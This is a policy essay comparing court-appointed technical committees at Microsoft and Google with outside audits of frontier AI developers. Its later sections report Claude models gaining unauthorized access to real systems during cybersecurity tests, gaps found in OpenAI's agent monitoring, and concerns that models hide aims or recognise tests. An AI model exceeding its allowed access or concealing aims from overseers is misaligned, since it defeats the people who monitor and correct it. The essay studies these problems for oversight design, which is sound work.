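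The Justice Department, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each chose one of the committee's first three members. Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly* reports that the department chose Tammy Savage, a former Microsoft executive, who chairs the committee. The states chose Gerry Campbell, a former AOL executive, and Google chose John Abowd, an economics professor at Cornell. Those three then selected Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor who studies online markets, and CJ Saretto, the chief technology officer of a legal services company. Mehta approved both in May 2026. Google's opponents chose two of the first three members, which gave them more influence than Microsoft's opponents had.

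### Pay, code and information

The parties soon disagreed about pay and term length. The government wanted full-time members on salaries comparable to those of senior Silicon Valley executives, while Google wanted part-time members paid more like expert witnesses, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Seeks Clarity on Roles and Pay for Oversight Panel* (2026). The government also proposed three-year terms. Google suggested one year, arguing that most of the work would come at the start, but Mehta asked whether that would mean renegotiating pay within months. Law360's *DOJ Allowed To Dictate Pay, Term Of Google Search Watchers* reported that he later sided with the Justice Department on both issues.

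The government's terms cost more but make the members more independent. Under Google's terms, a part-time expert on a one-year contract would have little time to learn Google's systems and would have to think about the next renewal. Google had some grounds for its position on pay, since it had to cover the cost and the workload may well fall.

Setting up the committee was slow, as the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) shows:

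| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Mehta appoints the first three members |
| 30 March | The three finish signing their service, confidentiality and indemnity agreements and start work |
| 2 April | The plaintiffs pass on the committee's request for Google's advice on security standards and an interview with a knowledgeable employee |
| 14 April | Google sends its first draft of the agreement on access to source code and algorithms |
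| 28 April | The committee confirms that Google has paid the expenses it submitted on 8 April |
| 4 May | The source-code agreement is still unsigned, and Google has not supplied the security information or named the employee |

The plaintiffs wrote this report, but it does show some cooperation by Google. When the committee demanded documents about Google's existing deals to share search results, the company produced some within four days. Mehta had also planned for a slow start by allowing one of the judgment's six years for setting up the committee. Even so, more than three months after the first appointments, the members still had no confidentiality agreement under which they could use their legal right to see Google's code. A law that gives outside experts access to an AI developer could avoid some of this delay by including a standard confidentiality agreement that applies automatically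 if the parties have not signed their own by a fixed date.

The plaintiffs had the right to approve Google's compliance officer, a power that Microsoft's settlement had not given them. They interviewed and rejected Google's first candidate. In March they accepted Terry Morrison-Wells, the head of enterprise risk management at Google's parent company, Alphabet, after confirming that she would supervise the employees who helped her with the job.

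Google and the plaintiffs also disagreed about what Google could see. Rivals must give the committee confidential information, such as business plans, and Google wanted its lawyers to see everything the committee "considered" in making a recommendation. On 29 May Mehta gave them access only to material the committee had "relied upon" to support the important parts of a recommendation. He worried that rivals would tell the committee less if Google saw everything. Google could still request wider access, and would get it if the rival did not respond.

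The dispute continued in June, when Mehta said that Google deserved more information about the committee itself but predicted that he could settle future disputes quickly (May, 2026, *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*). His distinction between material considered and material relied upon would suit AI oversight well. Employees, customers and independent researchers may give an auditor information about a developer, and some will keep quiet if the developer can read every message. But the developer still needs to see the evidence behind a finding to answer it.

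### The Knight-Georgetown blueprint

Arnao and colleagues think the Google committee should work like a small technical organization, with its own staff and an annual budget, because asking Google to fund each task separately would invite delay. They want engineers with hands-on experience, not just people who have managed engineers, because Google will often claim that something is technically impossible and the committee must be able to tell whether that is true. The committee also needs specialists in privacy, business and law, and its mix of expertise should change as the work moves from designing the rules to checking whether Google follows them.

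They also advise the committee not to wait for complaints. Google's compliance officer should regularly send it data, such as how long competitors wait for access and how quickly Google's systems answer them. The committee should test Google's compliance systems before Google uses them, and treat any dispute that lasts more than 30 days as a warning sign. Competitors need protection from retaliation, or they will not speak freely.

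One of the blueprint's contributors works for DuckDuckGo, a search company that stands to benefit from the judgment, and another works for an advertising company. Google's engineers would doubtless have given more weight to cost and leaks. But the advice about testing early fits what happened at Microsoft, where the committee got changes to Vista before its release but discovered the state of the protocol documentation only after years of work.

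### A monitor for Google's advertising business

In September 2026 another federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, decided what Google must do about its illegal monopolies in advertising technology, the software that sells and places adverts on websites. The Justice Department had wanted to break up the business. It had also asked for an independent trustee with full access to source code for six years, according to PPC Land's *judge spares googles ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*.

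*Google Ad Tech Monopoly Remedies Requires Behavioral Changes With Oversight* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Brinkema refused the breakup and ordered changes in conduct. She attributed the department's request partly to "a lack of trust" that Google would obey her order. She still adopted a proposal for a third-party monitor and a technical committee to check Google's compliance. *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* (CNA, 2026) calls the monitor internal, but *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) also describes one appointed by the court.

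The order lasts six years, as Google had asked, but Brinkema can extend it if Google has not fully complied by then. The Microsoft settlement entitled the plaintiffs to only one extension, and only if a court found wilful and systematic violations. Brinkema's version seems better for technical work, which can run late without anyone acting in bad faith.

Montoya, who contributed to the Knight-Georgetown blueprint and wanted a breakup, points out that the judge rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation. Her objection is serious because a publisher that reports Google to the monitor may depend on Google for much of its advertising income. The Microsoft judgment protected complainants better, since it banned retaliation against manufacturers and software companies and let the committee keep complainants' names secret.

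### Outsiders at AI developers

Frontier AI developers have so far admitted outside experts mainly by invitation. In 2026 OpenAI gave two researchers three weeks of deep access to test its system for monitoring the AI agents that carry out tasks for its staff. One researcher came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the other from Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. METR reported in October that the researchers had found gaps in the monitoring.

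OpenAI deserves credit for admitting outsiders who might embarrass it and leaving them free to publish criticism, a freedom the Microsoft committee never had. But OpenAI invited them voluntarily, and no law requires it to invite them back to check whether it has fixed the faults. Three weeks can be enough to test one system, but at Microsoft even experts with permanent access took years to get reliable documentation.

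Illinois will go further once the yearly audits under SB 315 begin in 2028. A developer will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny altogether, but it will probably hire and pay its own auditor, as companies do for financial audits. The table compares this arrangement with the others.

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Who may publish | Who can compel access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Technical Committee | Microsoft and the plaintiffs choose one member each; those two choose a third | Microsoft, on terms the plaintiffs approve | The plaintiffs, in court reports | The committee, under a court judgment |
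| European trustee, as planned in 2004 | The Commission, from Microsoft's candidates | Microsoft | The Commission | The trustee, until the court annulled the power |
| Google search committee | The Justice Department, the states and Google choose one member each; those three choose two more | Google | The plaintiffs, in court reports | The committee, under a court judgment |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI, by invitation | METR says it takes no payment from developers for evaluations | METR | Nobody |
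| Ordinary company audit | The company | The company | Usually the company, often only in summary | The auditor, as far as the contract or law allows |

The best evidence on who should appoint and pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some factories instead got auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors had systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected then polluted less.

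Random assignment might not be practical for AI audits, because judging a company's safeguards is much harder than measuring smoke and only a few firms could audit a frontier developer. But a state could collect a fee from developers and choose the auditors itself. The Microsoft judgment did something similar by making the company pay while the plaintiffs approved the spending. Of the arrangements in the table, the ordinary audit is most like the system that failed in Gujarat, so Illinois should be wary of it.

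Auditors will also need a different kind of access. An engineer can work out what Windows will do by reading its source code, but nobody can work out most of an AI model's behavior by reading its weights, the billions of numbers that are the equivalent of that code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss important faults. It recommends giving them access to the model's inner workings, the records of how the developer trained and tested it, and the means to train it further.

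Much of this access would be dangerous in the wrong hands, since a thief with the weights could run the model without safeguards. The office on Microsoft's campus is worth copying because auditors who work on the developer's premises and computers do not need to take the weights off site, and the developer can record what they do. The regulator should get those records too, because a developer could otherwise use them to find out which weaknesses the auditors were looking for.

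*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, like the test at OpenAI. The highest is continuous checking designed to withstand a developer trying to deceive the auditor. No AI company has reached that level. Microsoft's committee perhaps came closer, because it worked on site for years and had others search the code independently, but Microsoft was slow and disorganized rather than known to be lying.

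The conflict-of-interest rules would be difficult to copy. Many of the people who can test a frontier model worked for a developer within the past year or might want to soon, and a two-year ban on taking such jobs afterward would cost them a lot of money. The dispute over pay at Google suggests that compensating them would be expensive. A regulator could employ a few permanent members under strict rules and let them hire specialists for single tasks under looser ones. The Microsoft judgment did not allow this because it applied the same rules to staff and consultants.

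Auditors should also be able to publish their conclusions. Microsoft's committee could stay silent because the plaintiffs reported to a judge in public, but an AI auditor may have no judge to report to. Some details must stay secret, such as a working method for bypassing a safeguard. The auditor could give the regulator the full report, publish a version without those details, and say whether the omitted material makes the developer look better or worse. METR did this in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, disclosing that examples withheld from the public had lowered its opinion of the monitoring.

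## Testing whether the company complies

The Technical Committee could read Windows source code, but it still had to decide whether Microsoft's protocol documentation was good enough. The final judgments did not say how good it had to be. They required Microsoft to make the protocols available for outsiders to use, and the government took this to mean that a licensee should be able to use every function of every protocol. The committee tested the documents by having engineers try to use them and counting the places where they got stuck.

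### Building from the documents

Page and Childers explain that the committee's main method was to write a prototype of each protocol, meaning a working program that followed Microsoft's description. Suppose an engineer was building a server that lets PCs log in, and the document required the server to answer a PC's first message with a 16-byte code. The engineer could not go on if the document did not explain how to calculate the code. The committee logged each such gap as a documentation issue, prioritized it by how important it seemed, and sent it to Microsoft. Microsoft replied with an explanation or a corrected page, and the committee decided whether that solved the problem. The number of unresolved issues became the measure of how far Microsoft was from complying.

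The prototypes could catch faults that Microsoft's own checks might miss. Comparing each statement in the documentation with Windows exposed false statements but was less suited to finding missing ones, whereas a prototype fails if a statement it needs is either false or missing. The people building the prototypes also had not written Windows, so they could not unknowingly fill a gap from memory.

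Microsoft originally had to meet a series of short deadlines for each issue, which varied with the issue's priority. In May 2006 the Department of Justice told the court that the two sides had simplified this in February. Microsoft now had 60 days to resolve any issue that was blocking the committee's work and that the committee's engineers could not readily solve from the Windows source code or public information. It only had to make its best efforts on the rest. By this stage, therefore, the engineers could look beyond the documents.

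### The failed fixes of 2006

The committee put 71 outstanding issues on the 60-day list, and Microsoft began sending in its fixes. The results were poor at first:

| Microsoft's responses | Number | Share that fully resolved the issue |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 58 | 9% (five responses) |
| Second group | 17 | About 35% |
| Third group, after Microsoft added senior engineers and quality checks | 37 | About 66% |

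The three groups add up to more than 71, so some of the responses were presumably second attempts or answers to new issues. The plaintiffs wrote only that the fixes in the last group appeared to work. Still, the improvement is too large to attribute to chance. But it came late, since on 8 May Microsoft had closed only 18 of the 60-day issues, and 57 were past their deadline.

The less urgent issues show why the tester, not the company, should decide when a fault is fixed. Microsoft had marked many of these issues as closed, but when the committee checked a sample, slightly less than a third of the fixes fully resolved the issue. The committee hired a consultant to keep auditing Microsoft's responses to these issues.

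Muglia, Microsoft's server chief, studied the problem that spring and concluded that fixing issues one at a time was unlikely to produce satisfactory documents in the foreseeable future, and that Microsoft would have to rewrite large parts of them. The parties called the rewrite the "reset". The plaintiffs agreed with Muglia and quoted Machiavelli to the judge on the trouble and danger of laying a building's foundations late.

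Under the plan, the two sides would first agree on a specification for the new documents and then on a schedule. Microsoft would rewrite the documents protocol by protocol, and the results would need testing. Microsoft could build on a specification it had just agreed with the European monitoring trustee. The committee had reviewed two sample documents written to that specification and found them vastly better. The samples also resolved most of the critical issues that the committee's engineers had logged against the old versions.

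Microsoft delivered the rewritten documents in five stages, called "milestones". The new version had more than 25,000 pages, according to Page and Childers, while the original from August 2002 had 5,000.

In the meantime, Microsoft offered its licensees a deal under which they owed no royalties from April 2006 until the plaintiffs judged the documents for their protocols "substantially complete". In return, licensees had to report any faults they found, though they kept the royalty credit even if they found none. This gave Microsoft a small financial reason to finish the documents and licensees a reason to report faults.

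### Why a rising count can be good news

In May 2006 the plaintiffs warned Judge Kollar-Kotelly that the number of open issues might soon rise even if Microsoft made all the progress they could hope for, because its engineers would be busy rewriting the documents and would answer fewer complaints about the old ones. The largest rise came more than four years later, for a different reason. The later figures in this table come from the final status report that the Department of Justice filed in April 2011, and some were calculated by subtraction.

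| Date | Open issues | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | More than 900 | Issues with the rewritten documents |
| 30 April 2010 | About 1,130 | All open issues, calculated from later targets |
| 31 December 2010 | 6,018 | The committee's issues still awaiting a fix |
| 28 February 2011 | 803 | The same |
| 15 April 2011 | 216 | The same |

In June 2010 the parties agreed on a plan to finish the work before the judgments expired the following May. The committee would file no new issues after the end of the year, to avoid surprises in the last months. In December its engineers found far more faults in Microsoft's documents than anyone had expected, and the total reached many times its previous peak. The committee had probably searched harder because it was about to lose the right to file; the documents had not suddenly become worse.

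The number of open issues can rise while the documents improve, as an invented example shows. Suppose the documents contain 1,000 faults. In the first year a few testers find 100, and Microsoft fixes 60, which leaves 40 open issues and 940 faults in total. In the second year a larger team finds 400 more, and Microsoft fixes 300. The documents now have 140 open issues, up from 40, but only 640 faults in total. A judge who looked only at the open issues would conclude that Microsoft was falling behind.

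The count therefore needs other figures beside it. One is how many faults the testers find per hour, which should fall as the documents improve. Another is the share of fixes the committee accepts, which showed the trouble in early 2006. The 2010 plan also limited how many issues could stay open for more than 90 or 180 days, since a company can keep its total down by fixing easy faults and leaving the hard ones. Priority labels helped less because they did little to separate serious faults from minor ones. In February 2011, about 97% of the committee's outstanding issues had one of the top two priorities.

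Testers can also estimate how many faults they have missed by having two teams work separately. If one team finds 60 faults, the other finds 50, and 30 of these are the same, the second team has found half of the first team's faults. If it also found about half of all the faults, there are about 100 in total. The teams have found 80 different faults between them, so about 20 remain. This assumes that the teams work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. Faults that are hard for both teams to find will make the estimate too low.

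### How complete is complete enough?

When Kollar-Kotelly extended the judgments in January 2008, she considered Microsoft's effort and cooperation, licensees' use of the protocols, and the number of unresolved issues. She called Microsoft's conduct in many respects a model for companies in long litigation, but still held the company responsible for an "inexcusable delay". The unresolved issues were decisive because Microsoft had not delivered the "certifiably complete, accurate, and useable" documentation it owed its licensees. Page and Childers found that phrase eight times in her opinion.

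Page and Childers accept that the documents should be complete, accurate and usable, but they think the court measured this the wrong way. They read Kollar-Kotelly's word "certifiably" to mean that the committee had to certify the documents, which in practice it would do only when testing produced no more issues. No commercial software meets that standard. A company that sells a toolkit to programmers finds out what they want to do, writes tests for those tasks, and sets a release date. It then ships the product with known faults and fixes the ones that customers complain about.

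The committee had no release date and no customers. Microsoft paid all the costs, and the plaintiffs, who wanted the judgments to continue, decided whether the documents passed. Page and Childers therefore proposed that the court ask whether Microsoft was solving the problems of real developers. Of the 1,276 issues in Microsoft's figures for June 2008, only 12 were open issues that licensees had identified. Microsoft had also said that it knew of no licensee who had been unable to use a protocol because of flaws in the documents, and the plaintiffs did not contradict this.

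The European Commission had already used such a test. In late 2007 it accepted Microsoft's documents because they appeared complete and accurate enough to base a software project on, provided that Microsoft kept correcting errors. Page and Childers hoped that the programmers of Samba, free software that imitates Microsoft's servers, would now expose any faults that mattered. The Samba team had long experience of working out Microsoft's protocols from network traffic, and Samba's users would quickly notice if something did not work.

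The documents that Microsoft itself decided to rewrite would probably have passed under this proposal. Microsoft gave its assurance about licensees before the reset, when few firms had licences, and a developer who read the documents and gave up would never have filed an issue. The figure of 12 also understates licensees' difficulties. Microsoft explained in the same report that licensees usually put questions to its support staff, and that most questions never became documentation issues. If a licensee needs a Microsoft engineer to explain a missing step, the document still has a gap.

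The comparison with a commercial toolkit also assumes that the company wants its customers to succeed. A company that ships a bad toolkit loses programmers to its rivals, but Microsoft was writing for its rivals and so had less incentive to help them succeed.

Kollar-Kotelly's standard had a different weakness. Determined testers can always find another fault in 25,000 pages, or ask for more documentation. In 2008 the plaintiffs wanted documents explaining how the protocols worked together in complicated situations. Microsoft argued that the judgments did not require these, but agreed to write 19 of them by March 2009. The plaintiffs then warned that the list might change. A company in this position cannot know when it will have complied and may reasonably suspect that it never will.

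The plaintiffs eventually accepted documents that still had faults. On 15 April 2011 Microsoft had 492 issues left to fix, including those that licensees and its own staff had found. A week later the Department of Justice told the court that the documents were "of sufficient completeness and quality" for outsiders to use the protocols. Most of the open issues were in one subject area, where the committee had taken over the documents and was correcting them itself; only 34 were in the other documents. The committee's takeover was efficient, but it left nobody independent to check that part of the work.

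Page and Childers were right that the court needed a passing standard that didn't require perfection. But they would have left much of the testing to licensees, who had their own products to finish and could ask Microsoft for help. The committee could have had its own engineers attempt tasks that a real developer would want to do, such as building a server that shares files with Windows PCs. The documents would pass when the engineers completed every task without outside help and a second team, working separately, found few serious faults that the first had missed.

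### What would play the prototype's part for an AI developer?

The prototype worked because it turned a vague duty into a task for an outsider. Microsoft had promised that people could build from its documents, so the committee tried to build from them. Several of the duties that laws now place on frontier AI developers could produce similar tasks:

| Duty | What the tester would do | What would count as a fault |
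|---|---|---|
| Describe how the developer tested a model | Repeat the tests from the description alone | A missing step, or a score that does not match |
| Report serious incidents | Plant harmless fake incidents in the developer's records | An incident that the developer misses or reports late |
| Protect a model's weights from theft | Try to steal a dummy file stored in the same way | Any method that works |
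| Monitor AI agents inside the company | Have an agent attempt forbidden but harmless actions | An action that nobody notices |

The first of these is closest to what the committee did. Suppose a developer reports publicly that its model completed 14% of a set of cyberattack tests. An outside engineer would set up the same tests on the developer's computers, using only the written description. If the description did not state how many attempts the model got at each test, the engineer would log an issue, and the developer would have to answer it by a deadline. A model's answers vary between runs, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on how far the scores could differ. A gap of two points might be chance, but if the engineer's score was 31%, the difference would need an explanation.

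The test would also be expensive, because a single set of evaluations can use a lot of computing time. A regulator could save money by having only a few evaluations repeated, chosen at random after the developer had published its results. The developer would have to describe all of them properly, since it could not know which ones the tester would repeat.

Incident reports also have the problem of a rising count. In 2026 Anthropic searched for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, and found three incidents.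 In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a set it had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Known incidents thus rose by a third because Anthropic had looked in more places, which it did partly because an outsider had asked for files. A regulator who ranked developers by the number of incidents they reported would have rewarded Anthropic for stopping after its first search. A better measure would be how well each developer searches. If a regulator planted 20 fake incidents in a developer's records and the developer found 15, the developer's count of real incidents would probably be too low as well.

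The wider search found all four incidents again, which is mildly reassuring, as it is when two teams of testers find the same faults. But four is a very small number. Both searches also relied on AI to read the transcripts, so they may have missed the same kinds of incidents. Planting fake incidents would help show whether they did.

A security test has a more obvious limit, because a clean result only means that this team found no weakness in the time it had. The prototypes had the same limit, and a regulator can accept it if it repeats the test with different teams. For all of these duties, the tester and the developer can at least agree on what counts as a fault and whether the developer has fixed it.

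### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic also makes a kind of claim that is much harder to test. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the chance that the company's models could cause a catastrophe. One section deals with misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A misaligned model with access to an organization's systems might tamper with them or with the organization's decisions. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August because of the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

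The argument for "low" rests on eight claims. Some are about what the models can do, for example that they are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret. Others are about what they are inclined to do, for example that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behavior without Anthropic knowing. Others are about safeguards that would probably limit the harm if a model were misaligned. Anthropic also said it could be wrong, because its models might recognize tests more often than it believes, or their abilities might change suddenly as they get larger.

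METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared in October. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's checks. Their work was comparable to reading Microsoft's documentation closely without building the prototype.

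Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

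The doubt about detection is the more serious criticism, because nobody knows how often Anthropic's methods detect a dangerous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten is dangerous, and that the methods give a "low" rating to 95% of safe models but also to 80% of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, 855 safe ones and 80 dangerous ones would be rated "low". About 8.6% of the models with that rating would be dangerous, only slightly less than the 10% a reader would have assumed without the report. If the methods missed only one dangerous model in ten, the figure would fall to about 1.2%. Anthropic could publish the same "low" rating in both cases, but it should reassure a reader much more in the second.

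The argument from limited capability is easier to test, since an evaluator can give a model a difficult task and see whether it succeeds. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic was already using an unreleased model, which it called Model 2, that was noticeably better than its predecessor at many kinds of internal work. A developer that relies mainly on a model's weakness to argue that it is safe has to make the case again for the next model.

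### More access, but no agreed answer

In May, METR (2026) also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covers automated research, the risk that AI could speed up its own development faster than people can keep it safe. Anthropic had judged this risk very low. Much of its evidence came from a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to show much. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

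The miscounted answer is the sort of fault the Technical Committee used to log. METR could point to it, Anthropic could correct it, and anyone with the survey could check the correction. But METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release, including its own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

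For the August report, METR got far more access, including extensive data that Anthropic has not published. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic believed they had not, though it had become less confident. The threshold was double the pace of progress before AI began to speed it up. Even with a numerical threshold, the two sides could disagree because nobody can directly observe how fast the research would have gone without AI.

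METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could disclose the removal and state its overall conclusions about the risk. But it also found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it. More access would not have removed that uncertainty. The committee's engineers, by contrast, could run the server when they disagreed with Microsoft about what it did.

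### Claims with no specification

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk about verifying AI companies' safety claims. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks the claims are too vague to confirm or disprove. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model trustworthy or has only taught it to do well on those tests. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge it.

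Publishing the evidence would let other researchers find mistakes and check the evaluators as well as the company. A company might object that publication helps its competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for the removals. The Technical Committee was fortunate here because Microsoft's documents were meant for outsiders and had been public since 2008.

Microsoft's documents were also easier to check because a tester could compare each sentence with what Windows did, and Windows ran the same way whether or not the committee was watching. Testers can't make such a comparison for the claim that a model is unlikely to have hidden aims. Seeing the model act badly once might disprove the claim, but a tester could watch it act well a thousand times without proving it, particularly if the model can tell when someone is testing it.

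A regulator should therefore treat claims about what a developer did differently from claims about a model's inclinations. It could pass or fail a developer on whether it ran the evaluations it described, reported its incidents and protected its weights. For claims about a model's inclinations, it could require the developer to publish its reasoning, state which observations would change its conclusion, and let outsiders look for them. It should not treat a favourable review as a certificate. METR agreed with Anthropic's ratings each time, but it also found the evidence inadequate.

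Researchers can at least measure how well their methods find hidden aims. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what it was. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. A regulator could run such trials regularly, using some models with a planted flaw and some without, and publish how often each auditor is right. An auditor who scored well might still miss hidden aims that a model had developed by accident, because these could be harder to find than planted ones.

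## Penalties, extensions and private lawsuits

American officials responded to Microsoft's inadequate protocol documentation by extending their supervision of the company, first with its consent and then, for some of the rules, against its will. They never punished it for the inadequate documentation. The European Commission, which was waiting for much the same documents, fined Microsoft by the day.

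### A chance to cure, then extra years

The judgment, as the Department of Justice reproduced it in 2006, required the plaintiffs to give Microsoft a reasonable opportunity to fix alleged breaches of its disclosure duties and of the main rules on middleware. Microsoft got no such opportunity for retaliation or exclusive deals, whose effects are hard to undo later. Fixing a violation was no defence if it had been knowing, wilful or systematic. The judge could punish Microsoft for contempt, and if she found a pattern of "willful and systematic violations" she could extend the judgment once, by up to two years.

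The plaintiffs never asked for either. When Microsoft decided in May 2006 to rewrite its documents, it accepted two more years of the protocol licensing duty. It also agreed that the plaintiffs could apply for up to three further years, to November 2012, and promised not to oppose the application. Even if the judgment ended sooner, Microsoft would keep offering licences until 2012, each for at least five years. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requests Extension of Microsoft Final Judgment* (2006) said that the request did not reflect any belief that Microsoft had wilfully broken the judgment.

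The plaintiffs did well out of this deal. It extended the protocol duty, and the powers needed to enforce it, until November 2009, with an option for three more years. If the plaintiffs had proved a pattern of wilful violations in court, they could have extended every rule in the judgment, but only until November 2009. Microsoft avoided a finding of deliberate breach, which companies suing it for damages could have quoted.

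### "Extreme and unforeseen delay"

Most of the other rules, including the ban on retaliation against PC manufacturers and users' right to replace Microsoft's middleware, were still due to expire in November 2007. Ten states and the District of Columbia asked Judge Kollar-Kotelly to keep nearly all of them in force until November 2012.

The Justice Department opposed the extension in its *Brief of the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2007). The states had complained that no manufacturer was shipping a rival browser as the default. The department replied that the judgment only stopped Microsoft from blocking rival browsers and did not require anyone to choose one. Two months earlier, New York and its allies had told the court that the judgments had achieved their goals, and in 2006 all the states had agreed to extend only the protocol duty. The department warned that companies would be less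 willing to settle if a plaintiff could lengthen a settlement after admitting that it had worked.

Kollar-Kotelly granted the states a two-year extension instead of the five years they wanted. In her summary of the ruling for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, she based the decision on the "extreme and unforeseen delay" in the documentation. Everyone had expected usable documents by February 2003 at the latest, and five years later Microsoft still had not produced them. She had designed the rules to work together. For example, a firm that used the documents to build a rival server product might need PC manufacturers to install companion software, and Microsoft could pressure those manufacturers if the ban on retaliation had already lapsed. The delay had therefore kept the rules from being fairly tested as a package.

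Microsoft argued that the clause on wilful violations was the only route to an extension. The judge disagreed, because the judgments also let any party ask her to modify them at any time, and courts have a general power to adjust their own orders. The two sides cited different Supreme Court tests for using that power. Under a 1968 case, a court may tighten an antitrust order that has not achieved its main aims. Under a 1992 case, the party seeking the change must show that circumstances have changed significantly, and the change must be tailored to them. She held that the states met both tests. The second test also explains why she ended the extension in November 2009, when the protocol duty was then due to end. An extension to 2012 would have meant guessing that the delay would continue.

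The judge insisted that the extension was not a sanction, but she blamed Microsoft. In the full opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, she wrote that "practically speaking, Microsoft has never complied" with the protocol duty. The plaintiffs had found most of the problems, and Microsoft could have written good documents from the start if it had assigned enough people. She had never declared a violation because the parties had negotiated a way out of each dispute, so nobody had asked her to. She also doubted that declaring one on her own initiative would have helped.

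This reasoning suits technical work, where a company can fall years behind without anyone intending it. It was harsher on Microsoft when applied to the other rules, which no court had found the company had broken. Kollar-Kotelly answered that concerns had come up under almost every rule and that the Technical Committee had helped settle them. The Justice Department's fear about future settlements is hard to test. Microsoft agreed to another extension a year later, though it had already promised not to oppose one for the protocol duty.

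Page and Childers think the quarrel among the plaintiffs casts doubt on splitting enforcement of national antitrust policy between federal and state authorities. From November 2007, the middleware rules survived only in the states' judgments, so Microsoft owed different duties to different plaintiffs. The split also had a benefit, because those rules would have lapsed if the Justice Department had been the only plaintiff.

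The last extension, in April 2009, ran for 18 months. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Status Conference* (2009), this length was based on the Technical Committee's estimate of how long it needed to review the documents that server makers were most likely to use, with time at the end for Microsoft to fix the known faults. The parties also agreed that a forthcoming version of Windows could not justify another extension, since Microsoft would always have a new version on the way. The supervision lasted eight and a half years in total, although the original clause would have allowed at most seven, even if the court had found wilful and systematic violations.

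### Europe's daily penalties

The Commission fined Microsoft four times. The last column of the table compares each fine, converted at the exchange rate of the time, with Microsoft's net profit for that financial year.

| Date | Amount | Reason | Net profit | Days of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | €497 million | Abuse of its dominant position | $8.2 billion | 27 |
| July 2006 | €280.5 million | Incomplete and inaccurate documentation | $12.6 billion (year to June 2006) | 10 |
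| February 2008 | €899 million, later cut to €860 million | Unreasonable prices for the documentation | $17.7 billion | 28 |
| March 2013 | €561 million | The missing browser choice screen | $21.9 billion | 12 |

The four fines together cost Microsoft about eleven weeks of profit over nine years.

The two middle ones were "periodic penalty payments". SCL's *EU Commission, Competition and Computers* explains that an ordinary fine punishes a past violation, while a penalty payment is meant to end a continuing one quickly. In November 2005 the Commission gave Microsoft until 15 December to comply and threatened it with up to €2 million for each day after that. In July 2006 it decided that the documents were still inadequate and billed Microsoft for 187 days at €1.5 million each. It held back the remaining €500,000 a day because it had not yet ruled on Microsoft's prices. The Commission also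 raised the possible rate to €3 million a day from the end of that month, according to its announcement of the penalty, *12 juli* (2006).

Neelie Kroes, the competition commissioner, said it was the first time the Commission had had to fine a company for failing to comply with an antitrust decision. "I hope that it is also the last," she added (Kroes, *Speech Neelie Kroes op persconferentie over op te leggen boetes aan Microsoft*). But in February 2008 the Commission fined Microsoft for another 488 days, during which it had charged too much for the information. The fine came to about €1.8 million a day, well below the €3 million the Commission had threatened.

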